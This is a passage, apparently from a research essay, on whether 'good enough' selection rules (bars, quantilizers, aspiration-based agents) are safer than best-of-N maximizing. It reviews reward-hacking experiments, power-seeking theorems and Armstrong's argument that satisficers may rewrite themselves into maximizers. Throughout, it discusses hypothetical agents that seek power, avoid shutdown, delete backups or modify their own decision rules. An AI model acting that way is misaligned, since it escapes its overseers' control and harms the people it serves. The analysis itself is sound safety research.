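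| Answering model | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, pessimistic rule | ArmoRM, best-of-N | ArmoRM, pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

With the weak evaluator, best-of-N did worse than not selecting, while the pessimistic rule did slightly better. With the strong evaluator, the pessimistic rule lost some accuracy, and with Mistral-7B it lost a lot. With the other two reward models, the differences were about three percentage points or less.

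The comparison gives the pessimistic rule an advantage, since it used the best β for each case while best-of-N had to use all 8,192 samples. When the researchers also tuned N, the two performed similarly. They think this is because answers in these tests are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal in that case. The tests are therefore evidence that the pessimistic rule holds up as samples are added, but not that its best performance is higher than best-of-N's.

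### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, still pick the top-scored answer, but first lower the scores of answers that look unlike those on which the evaluator can be trusted. They argue that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative because it penalizes every departure from the usual answers, including improvements.

Their method borrows a device from reinforcement learning, where "curiosity" rewards an agent for reaching situations that a small network predicts badly. Yu and colleagues turn the reward into a penalty:

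1. Sample ordinary answers from the language model. No one needs to label them.
2. Train a small predictor network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of each answer.
3. At the moment of choice, draw N answers and compute each one's score and the predictor's squared error on it.
4. Subtract the error, multiplied by a weight, from the score.
5. Return the answer with the highest corrected score.

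The predictor should be accurate only on answers like those in its training data, so a large error suggests that the answer is also unfamiliar to the evaluator.

The tests used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the OASST reward model and up to 512 samples. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K, then applied it to GSM8K, the harder MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, which isn't limited to mathematics. They also tried choosing by the familiarity signal alone, with no reward score.

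| Test set | Rule | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward score | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | Familiarity alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| GSM8K | Corrected score | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | Reward score | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500 | Familiarity alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| MATH-500 | Corrected score | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward score | 17.3% | 1.7% |
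| BigBench-Hard | Familiarity alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | Corrected score | 18.5% | 11.0% |

The correction reduced the accuracy lost at large N on GSM8K, where accuracy at 512 samples was 9.6 points higher than with the uncorrected score. The paper reports a 15.5% improvement, but that figure compares the corrected score's peak with the uncorrected score's result at N = 512. The paper also describes accuracy as rising steadily with N, although its table shows a slight drop between the peak and the largest N.

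On the two harder sets, leaving out the reward model worked better than correcting it. The reward model was so misleading on BigBench-Hard that even a penalized version of its score lost 7.5 points between the peak and N = 512. A designer who doesn't know how bad the evaluator is would have trouble choosing the weight. The choice mattered fairly little on GSM8K, where accuracy at N = 512 was 80.2% with a weight of 0.6, 81.0% with 0.8 and 79.8% with familiarity alone.

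Surprisingly, a larger predictor that reproduced the reward model's representation more accurately was worse at detecting strange answers, probably because it also reproduced their representation. Training the predictor to match a random network, a common technique in reinforcement learning, helped much less, reaching at most 74.9% for N = 512.

Yu and colleagues report two examples of the penalty's effect. For one problem, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required format for the final answer. The penalty moved it to 996th place. For another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Some of the gain may therefore come from favoring answers in the required format, which would help less on tasks without one.

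In the cloud-bill example, this rule would help if the predictor rated plans to delete backups as unusual, but it might miss a plan that described the deletion as routine cleanup. Because the final step picks the top-scored of N samples, the only general bound on harm is still a factor of N.

### Robot actions and the filter-then-maximize rule

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies physical actions, using a simulated robot arm, whereas the tests so far concern answers to questions. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. Every few moments, the system samples N short movement sequences, simulates each one five control steps ahead, and carries out the one with the highest score. Half of the score measures safety and half progress on the task.

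The benchmark has 60 task cases, in which the robot must handle objects correctly and avoid obstacles and simulated human hands. The researchers ran each case ten times at each of six values of N from 1 to 75. They always executed the actions in an accurate simulator, but they gave the evaluator one of three faults:

- random errors of about 10 centimeters in the predicted position of objects
- a simulated arm that responded too weakly to commands
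- a simulated arm that responded too strongly

Safe completion means that the robot finished the task without breaking any safety constraint.

| Evaluator | N | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Faulty, average of the three | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Position errors | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm too weak | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
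| Arm too strong | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

On average, selecting with a faulty evaluator was still slightly better than not selecting. The faults removed about half of the gain in safe completion and most of the gain in safety. The perfect evaluator reached about 50% safe completion with five samples, so the remaining samples added little on that measure.

Some tasks had larger reversals than the averages show. On the hardest tasks involving human hands, with the arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Each percentage comes from 50 runs, so the drop in safe completion is six runs. A larger repetition with 18 runs per case found a similar drop, from 77% to 64%.

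Khattar and colleagues say they picked these groups after seeing the results. They also report that the evaluator's average score fell between N = 30 and N = 75 in this group, so the drop isn't a clear case of scores rising while results worsen. A clearer case came from a frying-pan placement task in which the evaluator had position errors. Between N = 5 and N = 75, the average predicted score rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while accurate scores for the same actions fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task, although it always did with a perfect evaluator.

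To find out where the violations came from, the researchers distinguished two kinds. Sometimes the evaluator predicted a violation, but progress on the task outweighed it in the combined score. A strict safety bar prevents this kind. At other times the evaluator predicted no violation and was wrong. To isolate these missed violations, they used a filter-then-maximize rule:

1. Discard every candidate with a predicted violation.
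2. Among the rest, take the one with the highest task score.
3. If nothing is left, take no action.

This rule was applied to decisions saved from runs with position errors at N = 75, in 40 of the 60 cases, using only the first 5, 10, 30, 50 or all 75 candidates. It chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 with all 75. For the other two faults, under the ordinary weighted score, unsafe choices that the evaluator had predicted to be safe also increased with N, from 17 to 50 for the weak arm and from 16 to 42 for the strong arm.

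Part of the increase from 95 to 161 unsafe choices may come from counting more decisions. With five candidates, the filter rejected all of them at 268 decisions, which the researchers left out of the count. With 75 candidates, at least one always passed. The added decisions were presumably made in awkward positions where most movements looked dangerous.

Khattar and colleagues conclude that no rule based on the evaluator's own predictions can filter out unsafe choices that the evaluator predicts are safe. That is right, but the frequency of such choices also depends on how the rule picks among the candidates that pass. An argmax picks the candidate with the highest task score, and an unsafe shortcut may well have it. A rule that picks at random among the passing candidates would choose missed violations only as often as they occur there. At decisions where something already passes, adding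 candidates wouldn't raise that share. The data needed to check this exist for the position-error runs, because the researchers scored every saved candidate in the accurate simulator.

They did test soft best-of-N, with N fixed at 75 and four values of λ. (They scaled the scores by their typical spread, so these values aren't comparable with the ones above.)

| Fault | Best λ of those tried | Safe completion, argmax → soft | Violations, argmax → soft |
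|---|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Position errors | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

These gains are modest, and the best λ differs for each fault. With 600 runs per figure, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two safe-completion rates is nearly six points, so a gain of about four points isn't conclusive. Two of the soft results beat the 49.8% that the argmax reached with a perfect evaluator. Chance could explain that, or the score could be a poor guide to the whole task even when it is accurate, since it covers only the next five steps.

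Adjusting the weights on safety and progress gave mixed results. On the hand-avoidance tasks where argmax had done worse, new weights raised safe completion to 86% at N = 75. Across all test cases, however, they made hardly any difference for the arm that was too strong and lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% for the arm that was too weak. For position errors, the fitting procedure set the safety weight to zero, and violations increased.

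### The missing comparison

None of the main experiments in these four papers compares plain threshold acceptance with argmax on true outcomes. Carey's experiments and SITAlign don't make this comparison either. Carey's experiments trained agents to copy top-ranked demonstrations, and SITAlign applied its threshold only to secondary objectives.

InferenceTimePessimism is the best stand-in for a plain threshold, because it rejects everything below a bar and its selection pressure doesn't depend on N. Its results suggest that a plain threshold would still perform well with a large budget when the evaluator is poor, but would do worse than argmax when the evaluator is good. On tasks where answers are either right or wrong, it would probably perform about as well as best-of-N with a well-tuned N. Unlike InferenceTimePessimism, a plain threshold treats all passing answers alike, so it should be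 less sensitive to huge overestimates but less able to use accurate high scores.

The robot study's filter stopped every violation that the evaluator predicted but none that the evaluator missed, which shows a limit of using a bar. The study provides little evidence about random choice among the passing candidates, because its rule always picked the highest-scoring one.

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate their theory with an invented curve in which true value is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is the score quantile. The curve peaks at u = 0.92 and falls to zero at the highest score.

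| Rule | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| One sample, no selection | 0.19 |
| Best-of-12, the best N (tied with 13) | 0.68 |
| Bar with q = 0.135, the best bar | 0.80 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.27 |
| Bar with q = 0.01 | 0.16 |

The best bar beats the best N here and needs only about seven samples on average. Best-of-12 has an 18% chance of returning something from below that bar, where the value is mostly low. But a bar that is too strict does worse than best-of-N with the same average number of samples, because all of its choices fall in the region where the evaluator is most wrong. The curve also favors bars because most of the value lies in a narrow band. On flatter curves, the two rules would perform more similarly at their best settings.

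A direct test could reuse the data that Khalaf and colleagues used, which contain 12,600 answers for each of 1,000 prompts, with a trusted score for each answer. The test would score the answers with a weaker reward model and, for each prompt, compare the average trusted score of answers above a bar with that of best-of-N at the same average number of samples. The data would be thin for very strict bars, since one that passes one answer in a thousand would leave about 13 answers per prompt. The trusted scores also come from a reward model, so the test would measure agreement with a better evaluator and would miss some mistakes that both evaluators make.

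## Dangerous actions that clear the bar

A bar sets the lowest score a system will accept and forbids nothing above it. A plan that reaches the goal by disastrous means, such as deleting the backups in the cloud-bill example, can therefore pass as easily as an ordinary one. Critics of "good enough" as a safety measure usually start from this fact. How much it matters depends on which plans pass and how the system picks among them.

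### Three designs that sound alike

People use "good enough" for three designs that behave differently:

- With a capped utility function, utility rises with the amount achieved up to a limit and then stays flat. The agent takes the plan with the highest expected utility.
- With a 0-or-1 utility function, utility is 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't. The agent again takes the plan with the highest expected utility.
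- With a bar on expected utility, the agent may carry out any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level.

An agent with a capped or 0-or-1 utility function is still a maximizer, even if its goal looks modest. *Mild optimization*, a reference article on LessWrong, gives the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink, with a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The agent still has a reason to do more after painting one car, because it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. It will prefer a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car to one with a 0.999 chance, and some more elaborate plan will have a higher chance still.

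Suppose the agent can think of three plans:

| Plan | Chance that at least one car is pink |
|---|---|
| Hire a painter | 0.97 |
| Hire a painter, inspect the car and repaint it if necessary | 0.999 |
| Take over every car factory within reach and paint everything pink | 0.999999 |

The 0-or-1 maximizer takes over the factories to gain less than a thousandth of a unit of utility. Capping utility at ten cars has the same result, because once every serious plan is expected to produce ten cars, the plans differ only in how likely they are to succeed. According to *Mild optimization*, such an agent would use all the energy it could reach if, for every plan, there were a slightly better one that took slightly more energy. The agent would stop earlier if the designer included a large enough penalty for effort.

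With a bar of 0.95, all three plans are acceptable. The agent could hire a painter and stop there, which neither maximizer would do, but it could also take over the factories. With a bar of 0.9999, only the takeover would be acceptable.

A 0-or-1 utility function is different from the pass/fail evaluators discussed earlier, which give every passing plan the same score, so best-of-N only breaks a tie. With a 0-or-1 utility function, an evaluator that estimates the chance of success gives the three plans above different scores, and best-of-N then favors the sampled plan that goes furthest to ensure success.

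### What a satisficer does with its freedom

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that the main problem with satisficers is that their behavior is undefined. In his example, an agent gets utility from paperclips and needs an expected utility of 0.5. It can reach this by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could also meet the target by sending out a second agent to turn the universe into cream cheese and then pressing the button, or by making people on Reddit invent creative ways of pressing the button and carry out the best one. The definition of a satisficer doesn't require it to do the minimum, even though we picture it that way, so a designer who wants small effects has to add that requirement.

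One reply is that human satisficers would simply press the button, because they also want to save time and effort. This is true, but it supports Armstrong's point, because a designer would have to give a machine the same preference.

The chance of a dangerous action then depends on how the agent comes up with its options. Suppose they come from a model that imitates office workers. Nine samples in ten are some version of pressing the button, and one in a trillion involves cream cheese. If only these samples clear the bar, the chance of choosing the cream-cheese plan rises from 1 in a trillion to about 1.1 in a trillion.

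A planner that builds plans by search has no such habits to fall back on, and different search methods would give very different satisficers:

- A planner that tries short plans first finds the button immediately.
- A planner that lists every plan it can construct and picks a passing one at random will probably do something strange. Any detour that ends with pressing the button is a separate passing plan, so elaborate plans vastly outnumber the simple one.
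- Some search methods, such as the A* algorithm with suitable estimates, complete the highest-scoring plan first. An agent that accepts the first passing plan from such a search does exactly what a maximizer would do.

So the same bar can produce a clerk or a maximizer.

*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* is more favorable to satisficing. It describes a siren world as a possible future built to look good to the people judging it, and warns that an unconstrained search for an attractive future may well land on one. The post treats this as a danger of optimization that satisficing doesn't share. But siren worlds clear any bar based on appearance, so satisficing avoids the danger only if they are rare among the futures the search turns up.

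### The satisficing-engine exchange

A commenter called mass driver defended choosing at random among plans that clear the bar, in a discussion of an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about superintelligent AI. The commenter proposed telling an AI to avoid the hundred or so most dangerous things people can think of, training it to generalize from that list, and testing it while it was only slightly smarter than humans. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky would object that the AI is a maximizer, so a single missed action would be fatal. A third said that catching every dangerous action is much harder than catching 99% of them.

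Mass driver answered with a "satisficing engine", which generates proposals for a fixed number of cycles and then picks at random among those whose estimated utility exceeds some level. If none qualifies, it does nothing. This is the batch form of threshold acceptance. The argument for it is that a maximizer will find the one cheat that everybody forgot to forbid, but there is no special reason to expect that cheat to make up a large majority of the engine's candidates.

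The reply was that instrumental convergence gives a special reason to expect dangerous plans to clear the bar. This is the idea that agents with very different goals find the same things useful, such as money, influence and staying switched on. If most ways to reach a goal involve gathering power, most plans that clear the bar will too.

Mass driver granted this for an engine with no safeguards, but thought it proved less than it seemed to. Suppose designers have penalized every catastrophic tactic except cornering the world's grain market, which nobody thought of. Power may be useful for almost any goal, but that doesn't imply that most candidate plans will involve grain. Whether such plans are twice or a thousand times as common as harmless ones depends on the planning algorithm and can't be worked out from general principles.

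The commenter then calculated that if dangerous plans outnumber safe ones ten to one, filters that catch 90% of the dangerous plans would make the odds even. The filters would be separate AIs on isolated computers, one judging only whether a plan is safe and another whether people could understand it. The other participant recognized the idea as quantilization and conceded the point.

Mass driver's point about planning algorithms seems to me the strongest in the exchange, but the arithmetic is too generous in two ways. First, even odds of catastrophe are not safe, and getting the risk down to 1% would take filters that catch about 99.9% of dangerous plans while passing all the safe ones. Second, the starting ratio is for the whole list of proposals, but the engine picks only from those above the bar. If one proposal in a hundred is dangerous, all the dangerous ones pass, and the bar passes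 one proposal in twenty overall, then a fifth of the passing plans are dangerous before any filtering.

### Turner's power-seeking argument

Alex Turner has given the most formal version of the claim that satisficers seek power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the danger comes much more from how easily a change of goal redirects an agent than from how hard the agent optimizes.

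Their simplest example is the video game Pac-Man. The player can be killed by a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. The satisficer picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3.

| Value of the ghost | Number of orderings | Maximizer picks | Satisficer picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Ghost | Ghost or one fruit, 50% each |
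| 5 | 2 | Fruit | Ghost or one fruit, 50% each |
| 0 | 2 | Fruit | Fruit |

Averaged over the six orderings, both agents survive two-thirds of the time, as would an agent that chose an outcome at random or always took the worst one. Any rule that depends only on values picks each of the three outcomes equally often across the orderings, and two of the three require staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli prove more generally that if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, at least n times as many rearrangements of any goal favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. Since a powerful agent can bring about more outcomes than a powerless one, most rearrangements favor power.

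The tendency is weaker for satisficers than the paper suggests. According to its summary of the example, two-thirds of the orderings strictly favor survival under every rule compared, including satisficing. Under satisficing, only one-third do, and the rest are ties. The theorem still holds, because no ordering makes the ghost more likely than the fruit.

The argument also assumes an agent that can reach whatever outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a difficult adventure game, far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most goals defined on the final screen require leaving that room. But DQN, an early deep-learning agent, explores too poorly to leave it, whatever goal it is given. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training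 methods will produce agents that a new goal can redirect more easily.

#### Does it apply to sampling from a fixed distribution?

Turner and Tadepalli cover best-of-N, satisficing and quantilizing, but in each case the agent is equally likely to draw any outcome. A language model or an imitation of a person doesn't sample that way, and the difference can reverse the result.

Suppose an AI system can accept being switched off, keep itself running to collect computers, or keep itself running to collect money. It samples actions from an imitation of a careful person, and each option that keeps it running comes up once in a million samples. As before, the scores are 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the bar is 3. Four of the six orderings now favor shutdown, because accepting it passes the bar and the system stays on only about once in a million decisions.

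In the other two orderings, accepting shutdown scores 0, and only the two dangerous options pass. As with the cloud-bill bar at 90, a system that samples until something passes will eventually take a dangerous option, while a system that abstains after 20 failed attempts takes one about 0.004% of the time.

Turner himself suggested imitation learning as a way around the argument, since an imitator's behavior tends toward what people do regardless of its utility function. This exception is weaker when a developer trains the proposal distribution with rewards. A different reward would have produced a different distribution, so retargeting is again a concern at the training stage.

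#### What counting goals can show

The theorems count rearrangements of a goal, but they don't imply that a developer is equally likely to produce each one. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this point against an earlier paper by Turner and colleagues, on which the 2022 results build. An agent maximizes the values it has, so what it would do if those values were shuffled among the outcomes tells us little about its behavior. Thorstad suggests that the natural way to rescue the argument is to claim that an agent willing to shut down was lucky, because it could easily have ended up with shuffled values. That claim needs evidence about training, which a count of rearrangements doesn't provide.

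Thorstad also shows how much depends on how we divide up the outcomes. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favor entering it. Either designers can solve the problem by telling agents about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all of its states as equivalent, in which case counting states was never a good guide. Splitting one outcome into several also changes the result for the Pac-Man satisficer. If three equivalent ghosts replace the single ghost, the agent dies three-fifths of the time over all orderings of five values.

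Finally, Thorstad objects that "power" in these theorems means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent could seek that kind of power to save whales. Showing that an agent would disempower humanity takes further premises about what it values and how far it would go.

I think the theorems are a good reason not to assume that satisficing is safe for a planner that considers every outcome it could bring about. They are weak evidence about a system that filters samples from a model of ordinary human behavior.

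### Choosing among passing plans on purpose

Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, accepted that Turner's argument applies to maximizers, satisficers and quantilizers. He proposed that an agent use explicit safety criteria to choose among the plans that meet its goal, instead of choosing by chance as these designs do. He doubted that the argument covers every scheme based on expected utility, because he saw no formal proof and suspected a hidden assumption of uniform random choice.

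Turner and Tadepalli prove a theorem for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, and it doesn't require uniform choice. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that also checks how much each plan would change the world.

Heitzig's group builds what it calls aspiration-based agents. SatisfIA, the project behind them, starts from a different kind of goal. A satisficer wants the expected total of some quantity to be at least a given value, and would be happy to maximize it. An aspiration-based agent wants the expected total to equal a given value. The basic algorithm works as follows:

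1. For each situation and each action, calculate the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent could achieve from there. These form a feasible range.
2. Adjust the current target to the nearest value within each action's range.
3. Pick one action whose adjusted target is at or below the current target and one whose adjusted target is at or above it.
4. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the current target.
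5. After acting, rescale the target to the feasible range of the new situation and repeat.

The project proves that this meets the goal exactly when the starting target is in the feasible range, provided the agent's model of the world is correct.

The SatisfIA team illustrates this with a shopping trip. The agent can walk to the market, which always works, take public transport, which gets it there two times in three, or stay home. At the market, it buys one or two packs of three apples. Walking therefore has a feasible range of 3 to 6 apples, public transport 2 to 4, and staying home 0.

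If the target is 1 apple, the agent can stay home half the time and take public transport the other half, buying one pack if it arrives. If the target is 3, the agent can meet it by walking or by public transport. Walking and buying one pack gives exactly 3 apples. With public transport, a target of 3 is in the middle of the range, so the agent aims for the middle of the market's range, 4.5, by buying one pack or two with equal chance. It comes home with 0, 3 or 6 apples, each a third of the time. Both options average 3 apples, but most people would prefer walking, and a criterion such as low variability would select it.

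An equality target doesn't make an agent safe by itself. The team warns that an agent asked to restore the global mean temperature could randomize between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. In the pink-car example, an agent aiming for exactly a 0.95 chance of success could take over the factories 95% of the time and do nothing otherwise. The equality removes the incentive to make success certain, but it leaves the choice of means to the additional criteria. There are usually many options, because many policies achieve a given average and only one or a few maximize it.

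Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend the method to several quantities at once. The goal becomes a region that the expected totals must fall in. For example, the agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each. Their algorithm guarantees this for a known environment that has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one. At every step, it can include one action chosen by any procedure the designer likes, such as one based on safety criteria, and it gives that action as much probability as the goal allows.

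SatisfIA's candidate criteria include how much the agent changes its environment, how novel its behavior is, and its capacity to change the world drastically. Heitzig adds measures of an agent's power at each step, but some of these, such as the number of states it could reach, require too much computation to calculate exactly.

The guarantee covers the totals but not the safety criteria, which are still heuristics. An agent that minimizes a flawed safety measure is optimizing hard again, on a different score. *Mild optimization* raises this worry about low-impact designs, which might behave strangely to eliminate the last tiny bit of impact, and proposes requiring only that impact be low enough. The cloud-bill agent could have a second bar that limits how much data a plan deletes. The plan to delete backups would then fail whatever its score, provided that the check recognized the deletion.

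SatisfIA's design also assumes a fixed, hand-written decision procedure that uses a separate model of the world, and the project rules out using a single large neural network to choose actions. Most current agents built on language models don't fit this design. They could still use a second criterion to choose among passing plans, but the proofs wouldn't apply to them.

### How small risks accumulate

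The risk of at least one harmful choice grows with the number of decisions, just as the risk of a wrong answer grows with the number of steps in a chain. If an agent makes 100 independent decisions, each with the 1% risk of harm from the cloud-bill example at a bar of 70, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Risk per decision | 12 decisions | 100 decisions | 1,000 decisions |
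|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the total risk over 100 decisions at 1%, the risk per decision has to be about 0.01%. If the bar passes one plan in ten and harmful plans always pass, then at most about one in 100,000 of the agent's proposals can be harmful.

The expected number of harmful choices is the same whether or not the mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that one agent in a hundred has a faulty evaluator and picks the harmful plan every time, while the rest never do. The risk per decision is still 1% on average, but the chance of at least one harmful choice in an agent's 100 decisions is only 1%. If the agent is faulty, all 100 decisions are harmful, so the expected number is still one. Independent mistakes give a company more chances to notice and fix the problem after the first one, but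 this helps only if the company can recover from that first mistake.

Selection can also raise the probability of a harmful sequence much more than that of a single action. Under Taylor's harm bound, selection can make an action up to 1/q times as likely in one decision. If an agent applies a one-in-ten bar (q = 0.1) at each of three steps, a particular three-step sequence can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely. Suppose a theft requires three steps, each of which the model would propose once in 10,000 tries. The theft would happen once in a trillion runs without selection, and could happen once in a billion with the bar. That is still very rare, but each extra step multiplies the factor by ten, and no single step has to look alarming to the evaluator.

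Limiting a ten-step sequence to a total factor of 10 would allow a factor of only about 1.26 per step. The bar would then have to pass roughly 79% of samples, so it would select only weakly.

The alternative is to sample complete ten-step plans and apply the one-in-ten bar once, so that the factor of 10 covers the whole sequence. But the evaluator then has to judge each plan before the agent has seen the result of the first step, and a plan that allows for every possible result gets very large. SatisfIA's researchers note that the number of complete policies grows exponentially with the number of situations, so quantilizing over all of them soon becomes impractical.

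## Why a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer

A satisficer may be able to reach its target by rewriting its own code to become a maximizer. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) argued that this is often the easiest way to do so. He concluded that designers should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless very well-made rules ban every version of this change.

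### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong's satisficer counts paperclips as utility, U, and has a target of 9 in expectation. It stops once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. It doesn't go on making more, as a maximizer would, and it doesn't keep recounting the ones it has. The argument has five steps:

1. Compare two situations that differ in one agent. In the first the agent maximizes U, and in the second it satisfices U.
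2. The maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected U. The satisficer sometimes takes a different one.
3. Expected U is therefore at least as high with the maximizer: E[U | an agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U | an agent satisfices U].
4. Suppose the satisficer has a strategy that meets its target. It could also become a maximizer and let the maximizer carry out that strategy, or a better one, which would meet the target too.
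5. If the strategy is complicated and the rewrite is simple, the rewrite is the easier way to meet the target.

Running a paperclip factory takes thousands of decisions, but changing an AI's rule from "take any option expected to reach 9" to "take the option with the highest expectation" might take one line of code.

Step 3 assumes that the maximizer is as capable as the satisficer and that other people treat the two alike. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where others penalize an agent for being a maximizer. One commenter suggested that a satisficer might make modest requests instead of taking over the world, because a takeover would arouse opposition. A maximizer could make the same requests if they were its best plan, but it couldn't avoid a penalty for being a maximizer. If a company shuts down any agent that edits its own decision rule, and the agent knows this, becoming a maximizer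 is worse than remaining a satisficer.

The inequality also uses expected utility as the agent calculates it. In the cloud-bill example, a maximizer would find the plan that deletes backups, which scores 95, while a satisficer would usually settle for sound savings that score 80. The agent would therefore count becoming a maximizer as an improvement.

### The game show

The commenter BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns those down.

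Before the toss, Sally works out what each version of herself would do. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9 after a win because it meets her target. Staying a satisficer is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. As a maximizer, she would choose the 10, which makes switching worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Only switching meets her target of 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer.

The problem is that Sally applies the same bar of 9 before and after the toss. Before the toss, she applies it to the average over both results, so a win has to make up for the 8 she gets if she loses. After a win, she compares the first prize with 9 and ignores the shortfall from losing.

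Sally could fix this by committing to refuse the first prize, a much smaller change than becoming a maximizer. Another commenter noted that an agent using updateless decision theory, which chooses a whole strategy in advance and sticks to it, would refuse the 9 without rewriting itself. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximizer in many situations. He added that one with limited computing power might still become a maximizer as a precaution, in case it couldn't work out every strategy beforehand.

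The strategy-choosing satisficer is still not quite a maximizer, because when several strategies meet its target, it can choose among them in its usual way. If Sally's target were 8.5, she could take the first prize and stop.

SatisfIA's algorithm also completes the game without rewriting itself. Before the toss, the feasible range is 8.5 to 9, so a target of 9 is the maximum. After a win, the range is 9 to 10 and rescaling moves the target to 10, so the agent refuses the first prize.

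### The objection to a bar on expected utility

Several commenters objected that the argument works only because Armstrong set the satisficer's threshold on expected utility. One gave the example of a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. Its expected value is 10 paperclips, so a satisficer with a threshold of 9 can accept it, although it will almost certainly produce nothing. An agent that maximizes the expected value of min(U, 9) counts any result above 9 as 9, so it values the gamble at almost zero and prefers 9 certain paperclips. This agent wouldn't replace itself with a paperclip maximizer, because the maximizer would take the gamble.

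When a commenter made a similar proposal, Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility function. He said that one kind of satisficer tends to become a maximizer and the other already is one, so the rest of the dispute was about words. The commenter agreed.

The reply is fair, but the two kinds of agent fail differently, as they did in the pink-car example. The capped agent has no reason to switch because it already goes to extremes.

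Whether Sally has a reason to rewrite herself also depends on the definition. A critic of the example said that it mixes up the two kinds of satisficer. If Sally's utility is capped at 9, the critic is right that she has no reason to rewrite herself, because a prize of 10 is worth no more to her than a prize of 9. If she instead has a bar on expected utility, the critic thought she would value the game at 9 and be content. But the game is worth 9 only if she refuses the first prize, and she can predict that, as a satisficer, she will accept it.

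Another commenter argued that a satisficer should want to stay satisfied, and so should prefer a guaranteed 20 paperclips to a 90% chance of an astronomical number. Armstrong answered that both options meet the threshold and that the agent has no motive to stay above it later. He had tried to design an agent with that motive but couldn't get it to work. If the agent must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold, it can blind itself or switch itself off once its expected utility gets that high, because its expectation never changes without new information.

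A third objection was that an agent with several targets couldn't safely maximize one of them. Armstrong suggested combining the targets. If U₁ should average more than N₁ and U₂ more than N₂, the agent can require the expected value of min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂) to be above zero. This is stricter than requiring each average separately. Suppose a plan has equal chances of beating the first target by 3 while missing the second by 1, or the reverse. It beats each target by 1 on average, but the smaller margin is always −1, so the combined requirement rejects it. This is easy to fix by taking the averages first and then the smaller margin. An agent that maximizes this quantity meets both targets whenever any plan does, so having several targets doesn't block the switch to maximizing.

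### Permission and preference

Armstrong's later post *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) gives the logic. Let g be 1 when expected utility is at or above the bar and 0 when it is below, so that a satisficer maximizes g(E[U]). If a maximizer prefers plan A to plan B, then E[U | A] > E[U | B]. Since g never falls as expected utility rises, g(E[U | A]) ≥ g(E[U | B]). The second inequality isn't strict because g can be the same for both plans. With a bar of 9, for example, plans worth 12 and 9.5 both get a 1, so the satisficer may choose the plan worth 12, as a maximizer would, but doesn't have to.

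Applied to the rewrite, this gives three cases, assuming that the rewrite costs nothing and nobody penalizes it:

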